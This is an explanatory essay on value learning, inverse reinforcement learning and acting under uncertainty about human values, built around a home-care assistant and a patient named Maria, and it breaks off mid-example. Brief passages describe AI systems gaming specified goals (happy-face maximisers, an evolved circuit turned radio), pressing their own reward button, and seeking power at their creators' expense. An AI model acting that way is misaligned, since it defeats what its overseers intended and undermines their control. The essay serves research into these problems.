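# Value Learning, Representational Alignment and Building Human Norms into an Agent's Decision Procedure

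## What does it mean to put values inside a decision procedure?

Value learning is the attempt to have an artificial agent infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, statements and corrections, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Representational alignment is a separate idea that comes from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) define it as the degree to which two or more information-processing systems agree in their internal representations. Roughly, systems are aligned in this sense if they group things similarly, for example if they all represent forgetting a pill as more like taking it late than like refusing it.

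Both ideas matter to value alignment, the wider effort to make autonomous systems act in accordance with human values. Researchers use that term loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that some authors use it to mean the coordination of objective functions, at least one group uses it to mean preferences over norms, and several do not define it. Part of the problem is that "an agent with human values" can describe machines that work in quite different ways.

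An example helps to tell them apart. A home-care software assistant reminds people to take their medicine and can message their families. It has detected that Maria skipped her medicine, and she has asked it not to tell her daughter. The assistant can tell the daughter, stay silent, or ask Maria again.

### The parts of a decision procedure

An agent's decision procedure is the process that turns its beliefs and values into an action. The assistant starts from beliefs, such as how likely one missed dose is to harm Maria and how likely the daughter is to help. It also describes its options, which already involves a choice, because the same act could be described as "tell the daughter", "send a text message" or "betray a confidence". An evaluation then rates the options or their outcomes. Finally, a choice rule selects an action from the evaluated options.

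The standard account of how evaluation and choice should go is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its article on expected utility, sets the theory out in terms of acts, states of the world that the agent does not control, and outcomes. The expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is a number for how good $o$ is. In words: go through everything the act might lead to, multiply how good each outcome is by how likely the act makes it, and add up the results. The choice rule is to take the act with the highest total.

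The encyclopedia's example is a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely. Taking an umbrella means a dry but encumbered walk in any weather, worth 5. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the rain holds off and 0 if it doesn't, so it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. Now change the values to 4 for dry and encumbered, 8 for dry and free, and 2 for wet. The order of the outcomes is exactly what it was, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips. So anyone who wants human values in an agent's utility function has to get right how much better people find one outcome than another, as well as which one they prefer. (The unit and the zero point don't matter, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.)

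It is easy to miss that expected utility theory assumes somebody has already sorted the possibilities into acts and outcomes. The encyclopedia's companion article on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), breaks expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", which ranks acts by their expected utility, but none of these components supplies a description of the options.

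There is also disagreement over whether a utility function describes anything real in the agent. Psychological realists hold that it corresponds to a quantity such as strength of desire, while formalists regard it as a convenient way to represent preferences. Formalists can cite representation theorems, which prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks options in the same order as those preferences. These theorems do not describe what goes on inside the agent. Values are inside a decision procedure only if the realist reading holds and the utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent itself uses when it chooses. It is not enough that an observer could fit such a ranking to the agent's behaviour afterwards.

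### Four places for normative content

Values, duties and permissions could enter such a procedure at four points. In Maria's case they would look like this:

- In the concepts that describe the options: the assistant represents telling the daughter as breaking a confidence, and not only as sending a message.
- In the utility function: an outcome where the daughter finds out against Maria's wishes gets a lower number than the same outcome with Maria's consent.
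- In a permissibility filter, which removes forbidden options before the agent compares the rest: telling the daughter drops off the list, and the assistant compares silence with asking again.
- In the choice rule: the assistant treats Maria's request as a reason for silence that serious danger to her would defeat, and picks the action that the undefeated reasons favour instead of the one with the highest total.

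All four designs might lead to the same conduct in an ordinary week, but they differ when the stakes change. If the broken confidence is only one term in the utility function, a large enough gain in Maria's health outweighs it. Many small conveniences for the family might outweigh it too, which many people would find wrong. A strict filter rules out breaking the confidence however large the gain, which seems right when a vitamin tablet is at stake but much less so when it is insulin.

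The other three places depend on the concepts. A filter against breaking confidences won't help Maria if the assistant describes the act as "send message to contact 2", or if its concept of a confidence covers only things that people have marked as secret in writing. This dependence is the main reason to expect representational alignment to matter for value learning.

Engineers have already tried putting values in some of these places. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) surveys attempts to build in rights as side-constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of its goal. One is constrained optimisation, where the agent maximises its score subject to fixed limits. The designers must specify the limits completely in advance, and the resulting systems tend to respect them only approximately. Another is an "ethical governor", a filter that checks the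 final output against moral constraints. For the choice rule, Gabriel mentions satisficing, which aims for enough of a good rather than as much as possible, and "quantilizers", which could leave an agent indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes.

More broadly, Gabriel suspects that the way a system is built limits the values it can be given. He is arguing against what he calls the simple thesis, the belief that engineers can first solve the technical problem of alignment and then load whatever values they like. A system that maximises reward over time has the same structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, so it should be easier to align with that theory than with one built on rights. He presents this as likely but does not demonstrate it. If he is right, engineers who choose among the four places are also partly choosing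 among moralities, and may not notice.

### Training from outside

All four places differ from training, which uses a score to shape behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward, a number from a rule that scores states or actions. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The learning algorithm changes the agent's policy, a mapping from situations to actions, so that the accumulated reward goes up. Textbooks commonly describe the agent as having the goal of maximising that total, as the chapter *Reinforcement Learning* does in its opening lines.

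Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that this description conflates a utility function, which an agent consults while choosing, with reward, which acts on the agent after it has chosen. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot drops rubbish into a bin, each press strengthens the computations that got the rubbish there, such as those for spotting rubbish and grabbing it. This makes the robot more likely to repeat what it did, but the robot doesn't need to represent the button, let alone want anyone to press it.

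Turner argues that training can keep the policies that score well without producing policies that aim at the score, because selection favours everything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours aiming at reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal happens to be the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. His other example is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about many other things.

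Turner acknowledges several limits to his argument. It addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy from experience without using a model of the environment. Other algorithms provably find the best policy for a given reward function. One is value iteration, which repeatedly updates a table of estimates for every state until they converge. Turner thinks, however, that agents in the real world never meet the conditions of such proofs. He also grants that some people do care about reward for its own sake. His argument rests on the mechanism of learning rather than on an experiment. This is enough to show that a reward function does not automatically become the agent's utility function, but it gives weaker support to his further claim that reward probably won't be what trained agents mainly care about.

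Suppose a company trains Maria's assistant on thousands of conversations, and human raters mark it down for every broken confidence. The finished policy may keep Maria's secret because it represents the confidence and gives it weight, or because it has picked up a habit of never messaging relatives, which earned the same marks. If no training conversation separated the two policies, the scores can't either, and the difference will appear only when Maria asks the assistant to ring her daughter. Training can produce any of the four kinds of inner structure in a network, but it doesn't guarantee any of them.

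### Why learn values instead of writing them down?

The obvious way to give an agent values is to write them down, and value learning grew out of arguments that this fails. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, takes up an earlier proposal by Hibbard: train a system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, then build a machine that acts so as to produce as many of them as possible. The highest score, Soares points out, goes to a machine that manufactures vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures with happy faces. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. One could require real humans, and the machine might drug them; one could forbid drugs, and it might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Each ban closes a route and leaves the aim as it was. (The point carries over to permissibility filters. A filter in front of a bad utility function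 leaves an agent that searches for the nearest permitted way to do something people don't want.)

Soares argues that the written goal lacks information about most of what matters. It specifies the number of happy-looking objects but not their size or moral worth, so a strong optimiser pushes both to extremes. His evidence is mostly thought experiments about machines far more capable than any that existed in 2015, but he gives one real case, in which researchers used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm found a solution nobody had thought to rule out, turning the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines.

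Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that established moral theories do no better as specifications. A powerful machine that maximises pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever, and a machine that minimises suffering might painlessly kill everyone. Lists of rules fail because rules conflict or leave situations uncovered. In Maria's kitchen, "keep confidences" and "protect the patient's health" already conflict over one pill. Soares also describes human goals as culturally laden and dependent on context. The same message to a daughter can be a kindness in one family and a betrayal in another.

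Some researchers therefore propose that the agent learn its values. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described "value learners", agents that begin with an unknown utility function, gather evidence about it, and maximise it as they learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likens this to how children acquire values. Soares compares it to image recognition, where hardly anyone could write down a rule for spotting cats in a video, but people can train a system to spot them. Dewey's design puts the learned content in the utility function and keeps maximisation as the choice rule.

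Learning a value does not guarantee acting on it. Soares notes that people know natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, yet they use contraceptives with a clear conscience. A machine could likewise work out exactly what its operators meant and not act on it, unless its builders have connected that knowledge to its choices. The machine may also learn the wrong values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether learned or written by hand, often mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. An assistant would make this mistake if it learned to value Maria swallowing her tablets as an end in itself, because her doctor prescribed them for her health.

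Under Dewey's definition, a value learner can also work only if its designers tell it what counts as evidence about the unknown utility function. The assistant's evidence so far is one skipped dose and one request. Maria may have forgotten the pill, she may hate what it does to her stomach, or she may want her daughter to stop worrying, and each of these fits what she did.

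## Can human values be inferred from what people do?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual method for inferring what people value from how they behave. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it, whereas the inverse method starts with a policy, in the form of a person's choices, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Researchers use "reward function" here to mean whatever the person cares about. The method goes back to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

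To infer Maria's values, an observer first records what she does in which situations. This takes some interpretation, and an observer whose concept of a skipped dose differs from hers will record her behaviour incorrectly. The observer then assumes a planner, a model of how she turns what she values into behaviour, mistakes included. The simplest planner always picks the best available action. Finally, the observer searches for a reward function that this planner would turn into the recorded behaviour. Many reward functions usually qualify, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that the rule in the earliest papers was to choose the reward function under which the person's actual policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

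A machine that copies a person without inferring her reward function repeats her mistakes, and it has little evidence about what to do in situations where nobody has watched her. A reward function is also usually much shorter than a policy and easier for people to inspect.

### Allowing for noise

Real people are inconsistent. Maria takes her pill on some days and skips it on others, which no planner that always picks the single best action can reproduce. Most later work therefore uses a noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better options win more often but not always:

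$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a'))}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward of action $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what she values more. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest reward.

Suppose Maria skips her pill 7 times in 10. Dividing the probability of skipping by the probability of taking the pill removes the denominator and leaves

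$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \exp\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{skip}} - R_{\text{take}})\big)$$

so $\beta$ times the reward difference is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The data fix the product of the two numbers and neither number separately.

| $\beta$ | Reward of skipping minus reward of taking | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | Maria mildly prefers to skip and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | Maria strongly prefers to skip and chooses carelessly |
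| −1 | −0.85 | Maria prefers to take the pill and tends to do what she likes less |

All three rows predict 7 skips in 10, and watching her for another ten years at the same rate would leave them tied.

The difference between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ is often harmless. If Maria is equally careless about everything, the smaller $\beta$ multiplies all her rewards by ten without changing which options she prefers. The difference matters when her carelessness varies between choices. Suppose she also phones her daughter instead of watching television on 9 evenings in 10, which gives a product of $\ln 9$, about 2.2. With $\beta = 1$ for both choices, phoning matters to her more than twice as much as skipping the pill. If she is careless with pills ($\beta = 0.1$) and careful with phone calls ($\beta = 1$), skipping the pill matters nearly four times as much as phoning.

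Ordinary forgetfulness can produce the same data as the seemingly perverse negative $\beta$. Maria may want to take the pill but forget it most mornings because it is due before she is fully awake. A noisy-choice model with a positive $\beta$ assumes that people choose the worse of two options no more than half the time, so under that model, 7 skips in 10 imply a preference for skipping. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that repeated mistakes distort the inferred preferences. They cite work by Evans and colleagues that builds particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the planner and infers them together with the preferences. This helps only with biases that someone has thought to include.

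### What if nobody assumes a planner?

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone. They made the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy perfectly, so more observation would add nothing.

In their set-up, a planner $p$ is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit Maria if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. So Maria's behaviour is compatible with her caring about her health, only about tidy cupboards, or about nothing.

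This could be costly for an assistant that acts on her behalf. Define the regret of a policy as the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy $\pi$ the assistant adopts,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

If the assistant's worst possible mistake would lose 100 units of reward, then the policy it chooses loses at least 50 under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

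Researchers already knew that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If a person chooses perfectly, an observer can remove the troublesome part of that ambiguity by watching her in enough different environments. This doesn't work when the observer doesn't know how she turns her reward function into choices, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every environment.

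The paper's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, doesn't help rule out a planner that ignores what the person wants, even though such a planner seems implausible. Scientists normally rely on the razor to rule out the endless silly hypotheses that fit their data.

1. Measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. This is called Kolmogorov complexity, and it is the most general version of Occam's razor that the two authors know of.
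2. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit Maria can compute her policy by running the planner on the reward function. A pair that fits therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
3. Some absurd pairs are barely longer than the policy. In one, the planner ignores its input and the reward is zero for everything, so Maria wants nothing and just behaves as she behaves. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever she does at each moment and 0 for anything else, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward. On this account every forgotten pill was exactly what she wanted. A further pair reverses both parts, so that she always does what she hates most.
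4. Any pair that fits has a mirror image that fits too. Put a minus sign in front of every reward, and use a planner that flips the sign back before it starts. The extra code is tiny, so a sensible account of Maria and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
5. The sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to contain a great deal of information about where she goes wrong and by how much.

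The proofs of the claims about absurd pairs and mirror images assume a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express operations such as flipping a sign in a few characters. The assumption is necessary because program length depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account of Maria is the single character 0. Most people would accept the assumption, although what makes a language reasonable is an open question.

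The last step is only a conjecture. One argument for it uses anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, shifts what they will pay for things. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's values and errors would have to include every such detail. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The theorem doesn't depend on this step, though. If the conjecture is false, the sensible account ties with the absurd ones on simplicity instead of losing to them, and the razor still gives no reason to choose it. The mirror image alone would be enough to cause harm, because an assistant that settled on it would predict Maria perfectly and work against her in everything.

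*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later forum post by one of the two authors, compares the problem with physics. No amount of data changes the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory can be used to make predictions, but the assistant needs Maria's preferences to decide what to do for her, and the two mirror-image accounts of them call for opposite actions.

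### Normative assumptions

Still, people often judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour "normative assumptions". They see the problem as a case of David Hume's point that a description of how things are cannot, on its own, establish how they ought to be.

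Economists make a strong assumption of this kind when they use revealed preference, which takes people to prefer whatever they choose. The noisy-choice model with a positive $\beta$ assumes only that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which is enough to rule out the bottom row of Maria's table. A more everyday assumption is that when Maria groans at finding yesterday's pill beside the kettle, she regrets missing it. We have to assume this because the groan is also behaviour, and the absurd account in which she is rewarded for whatever she does fits it too.

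Observing how a person reaches a decision internally gives valuable evidence about their values beyond what their actions show, but interpreting that evidence also takes assumptions. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she has to call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, in which case her reward function is the exact negative of the first one. Alice calls. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are *below* one half, she wants to lose to him. An observer with access to her decision procedure could tell these cases apart, but only by knowing which quantity in it stands for her chance of winning, and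 quantities in a brain are not labelled.

These assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements and sees them buy the product may conclude that they like it. Perhaps the customers chose well and the advertisement revealed what they wanted, or perhaps their wishes stayed the same and the advertisement pushed them into acting against them. Purchase records fit both explanations. Similarly, if an assistant sends Maria twenty reminders a day and her compliance rises, the increase alone doesn't show whether she is doing what she wants or being pushed into acting against her wishes.

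Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the theorem makes value learning hopeless. It is too strong to assume that people are perfectly rational, or rational apart from random errors, and too weak to assume only that simpler explanations are better. They hope that a few modest assumptions between these extremes would make it possible to infer people's values from data, but they do not say which assumptions would be enough.

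### How wrong can the planner be?

Any planner that a researcher writes down will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the planner lead to only small errors in the inferred values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Oxford computer scientists, analyzes mathematically what remains true of the reward function inferred with each standard planner when people actually behave according to some other model. The planner that always chooses perfectly tolerates no error, but with the noisy-choice planner, the inferred reward function still has the same best policies as the true one under many kinds of error.

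None of the standard planners, however, is robust to a mistake about how the environment works or how heavily the person discounts the future. An observer would make the first kind of mistake by thinking Maria's tablets work within hours when they take weeks, and the second by underestimating how much she cares about next year compared with this morning. The proof assumes very little about how people compute their choices, so a better planner of the same general type probably won't help.

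The observer's model of the planner has much less room for error if it must lead to the right ranking of all policies, not just the right choice of the best one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that with the maximal causal entropy model, a close relative of the noisy-choice planner, the ranking is preserved only if the observer's error is about the amount of noise. Noisy choice behaves similarly. This fits Maria's table, where using 1 in place of 0.1 throughout leaves the order of her preferences unchanged. This tolerance does not cover the case where she is careless with pills and careful with phone calls.

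Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very mild mistake in the planner can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. This doesn't show that a typical mistake is disastrous. But the theorem about unknown planners showed that an observer must assume something about how people choose, and these results show that an approximately true assumption may not be enough to infer their values reliably.

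### Inferring values from other values

Even if the planner were perfect, Maria would never have the chance to show what she thinks about most of the things that could happen to her. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, though he has never had occasion to run away from one. Statistics about other people can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy. They are less useful for choices that depend heavily on personal circumstances, and no use for unprecedented events. The problem also grows with the machine's power, because the more outcomes it can bring about, the more preferences it has to infer.

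De Font-Reaulx points out that people easily predict what others value, though many researchers regard human values as too messy for this kind of prediction. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health, which he surely values. People value many things as means to other things, so an observer can infer the means from the end or the end from the means. If Miriam doesn't want flu and believes that vaccination prevents it, she will value being vaccinated. If she turns up for a flu shot, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated and, from that, that she wants to avoid flu.

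He proposes a formula for this. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$, what it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact on $x_i$ is the expected value with respect to $x_i$ if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. Her expected value is −1 with the vaccine and −4 without it, so the vaccine is worth 3 to her even if she places no value on the injection itself. It would be worth nothing to her if she were already immune.

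An ordinary utility function can represent that Miriam prefers being vaccinated, but not that she prefers it because she wants to avoid the flu. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might therefore treat vaccination as rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx wants value learning to use networks of causes and effects that make such reasons explicit.

This is a good answer to the problem he sets himself, but it doesn't refute the theorem. His inferences work because he explicitly assumes that Miriam chooses effective means to her ends. Without that assumption, the opposite values fit her behavior too. If flu is worth +10 instead of −10, the formula makes the vaccine worth −3, and a Miriam who reliably picks the option she values least still gets vaccinated. Changing every sign leaves the links between her values just as orderly. The formula also needs some intrinsic values to start from and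 can't supply them.

He also has evidence beyond behaviour, from neuroscience that explains motivation by expected-value computations in the brain. This makes his assumption about the planner more credible, though someone still has to decide which signals stand for good and which for bad, as with Alice's poker procedure. He leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief, such as when someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless.

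### Using causal knowledge

In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) uses causal knowledge differently, to limit which utility functions are reasonable. Decision theorists usually let a person's preferences depend on one another in any way, but Vassend thinks facts about cause and effect should often restrict how they do. If a headache pill turns out to have no effect on headaches, the value of taking it should stop depending on whether one has a headache.

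The principle uses conditional value. The value of $x$ given $y$ is what $x$ adds once $y$ is there: $u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$. The principle, which he calls the value Causal Markov Condition, is that once an observer fixes the direct effects of something, its remaining contribution to value doesn't depend on anything else except possibly its own causes.

In his main example a doctor is considering an antibiotic. The drug can relieve symptoms and can cause an adverse reaction, and these in turn affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. Some patients have a risk factor that also makes the adverse reaction more likely. Before anyone knows how the patient will respond, the risk factor obviously matters to the decision. But suppose the doctor assumes that the symptoms will ease and that there will be no reaction. The risk factor then has nothing left to add to the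 value of giving the drug:

$$u(\text{drug} \mid \text{relief}, \text{reaction}, \text{risk factor}) = u(\text{drug} \mid \text{relief}, \text{reaction})$$

If new research shows that the risk factor doesn't cause the reaction, and the risk factor shares no other effect with the drug, the doctor should stop considering it when evaluating the drug.

The condition holds only if the causal model includes every shared effect of the things in it. For example, someone may think the value of orange juice has nothing to do with their medicine, then learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. That effect has to go into the model, and their utilities should change with it. The condition doesn't cover some considerations. How bad a lie is might depend on whether utilitarianism is true, which doesn't cause anything.

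In practice, Vassend's method lets an interviewer ask people far fewer questions. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations to evaluate, but if each variable has at most two direct effects, the method needs at most about 80 judgments. When the causal picture changes, only the judgments about the affected variables need revising.

Vassend suggests that the condition could also narrow the search in inverse reinforcement learning, where too many reward functions fit the data, but he has not tested this. It would presumably remove some candidates, such as a reward function on which Maria's pill matters more on days when an unrelated neighbour is away. But the condition consists of equations between differences in value, which still hold if every utility changes sign or if every utility is zero. It therefore can't rule out the mirror-image Maria or the Maria who wants nothing. The condition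 is also a normative assumption in the theorem's sense, though a fairly modest one, because it is a claim about how utilities ought to fit together.

### Learning several named values at once

The most developed of these proposals breaks a person's values into named parts. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of values that matter in a domain, such as efficiency and sustainability for car journeys. The system first learns what each value means in that domain, as a reward function that scores how well actions serve that value. It then learns each agent's value system, which is the weight the agent gives each value.

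In one illustration, a driver chooses between a route through the city centre and a motorway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway even though it is less efficient.

The system learns the meanings from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. It learns the weights with a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which simulates an agent with guessed weights and adjusts them until the simulated agent takes each action in each state as often as the real agent does.

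The team tested this in two simulated worlds. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building and balances professionalism against proximity (here, saving as many people as possible whatever the danger). In Roadworld, drivers cross part of the Shanghai road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Rankings based on the learned meanings were correct for over 98 per cent of pairs of action sequences in Firefighters and for all pairs in Roadworld.

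The learned weights in Firefighters were almost exactly right, with errors of about 0.002 or less. Together, the learned meanings and weights correctly predicted more than 99 per cent of agents' preferences between pairs of action sequences.

In Roadworld, the system reproduced the drivers' behaviour perfectly but still got some of their values wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the system inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Fast roads tend to save both fuel and time, so it is hard to tell from a driver's routes which of the two they value. The error makes no difference as long as fast roads also save fuel. If the city switched to cars that use least energy at low speed, a navigation assistant with the learned weights could start sending this driver on slower routes to save energy, which they don't care about.

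These tests leave out the hardest part of the problem. The agents were simulated and built to choose rationally, and in Firefighters the same kind of noisy planner both generated and interpreted the behaviour. The researchers also fitted the weights to the agents' complete policies rather than to a sample of their actions. The results show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but a person like Maria, who forgets things, would fit those assumptions less well.

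Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explicitly assume that someone has already identified the relevant values, that everyone understands them in roughly the same way, and that experts can judge how well actions serve each one. They also assume that agents choose rationally according to their values and that no agent prefers to work against a value, so the weights can't be negative. These last two assumptions together exclude the mirror image by stipulation.

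All three proposals supply the kind of assumption the theorem requires, and none shows that behaviour alone is enough. This is less damaging than it may sound, since few would reject the assumption that people mostly try to get what they want. But the proposals have no way to establish that it holds for the particular choice the machine is interpreting. Maria mostly tries to get what she wants, but she may still have forgotten the pill this morning. An assistant that allows for this has to consider more than one explanation of her behaviour, and decide whether to ring her daughter before it is clear which is right.

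## How should an agent act while it is unsure what people value?

An agent that can't tell which account of Maria's values is right can let all the plausible accounts influence its choice. Dewey's value learner works this way. As LessWrong's *Value Learning* describes the design, the agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability in light of the history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. It then takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

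$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history that could follow from the action, $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of that history given the action, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given that history. To evaluate an action, the agent scores each possible history with every candidate utility function and adds up the scores, giving more weight to likelier histories and to the utility functions that each history makes more plausible.

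Suppose the assistant has narrowed Maria's values down to two possible accounts. In one she values her privacy most, and in the other she values her health most and would be glad, on reflection, if her daughter knew. Asking her again lowers the value of the outcome by 1 because it annoys her, but her answer settles which account is right.

| | Privacy first (probability 0.6) | Health first (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
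|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | −10 | +10 | −2 |
| Stay silent | +4 | −6 | 0 |
| Ask Maria, then do what suits her | +3 | +9 | 5.4 |

Asking is clearly the best option, because telling and staying silent are each bad on one of the two accounts, while asking lets the assistant choose after it knows which account is right. The assistant therefore asks even though nobody programmed it to like asking questions. An agent that simply acted on the likelier account would have stayed silent and been wrong four times in ten.

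This calculation averages two utility functions, so it needs a common unit for them. Ordinary expected utility theory doesn't, because it uses a single utility function, whose unit is arbitrary. If a programmer multiplied the health-first values for telling and silence by ten, they would describe the same preferences, but the average for telling would rise from −2 to 34 and the average for silence would fall from 0 to −21.6. Evidence about what Maria prefers on each account doesn't determine how to convert between the two accounts' units, so the designers have to choose a conversion rate.

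### Values or a reward signal?

Dewey proposed this design as an alternative to an agent that maximises a reward signal. If the assistant's aim were to collect as many presses as possible of a thumbs-up button, it would do well to press the button itself. For a value learner, the button is only evidence about Maria. If the assistant presses it, that reveals nothing about what she values, so a sensible $P(U \mid h)$ stays where it was and the assistant gains nothing. (This comparison is between agents that do the calculation when they choose, which, as Turner argued, a network trained with a reward signal may not do.)

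The best-known theoretical reward maximiser is AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs a vast class of computable hypotheses about its environment and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that such an agent would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI's mathematics from rewards to any continuous utility function over histories, and prove that an optimal policy still exists. Dewey's inner sum assigns a number to each history, so it qualifies as such a function if it is continuous.

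The extension raises a problem that was not apparent with rewards. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict the beginning of a history and then stop predicting anything. This can be interpreted as a chance that the agent dies, in which case someone must decide how good an unfinished history is. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what comes next. Their results show that a universal agent can have goals other than reward, but they leave open where the right utility function, or the right $P(U \mid h)$, would come from.

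### Assistance games

Dewey's formula treats Maria as just one more source of observations, but she knows that the assistant is trying to learn what she wants, and she can help it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a two-player game, which most researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both see the state of the world and each other's actions. They receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human values. Only the human sees $\theta$, which stays fixed throughout the game. Both players begin with the same probability distribution over its possible values.

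The robot aims to maximise the human's reward without adopting her desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its own probabilities over $\theta$, without remembering the whole history.

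They also proved that a human is generally a poor teacher if she behaves as inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes, doing what is best for her as if nobody were watching. In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely.

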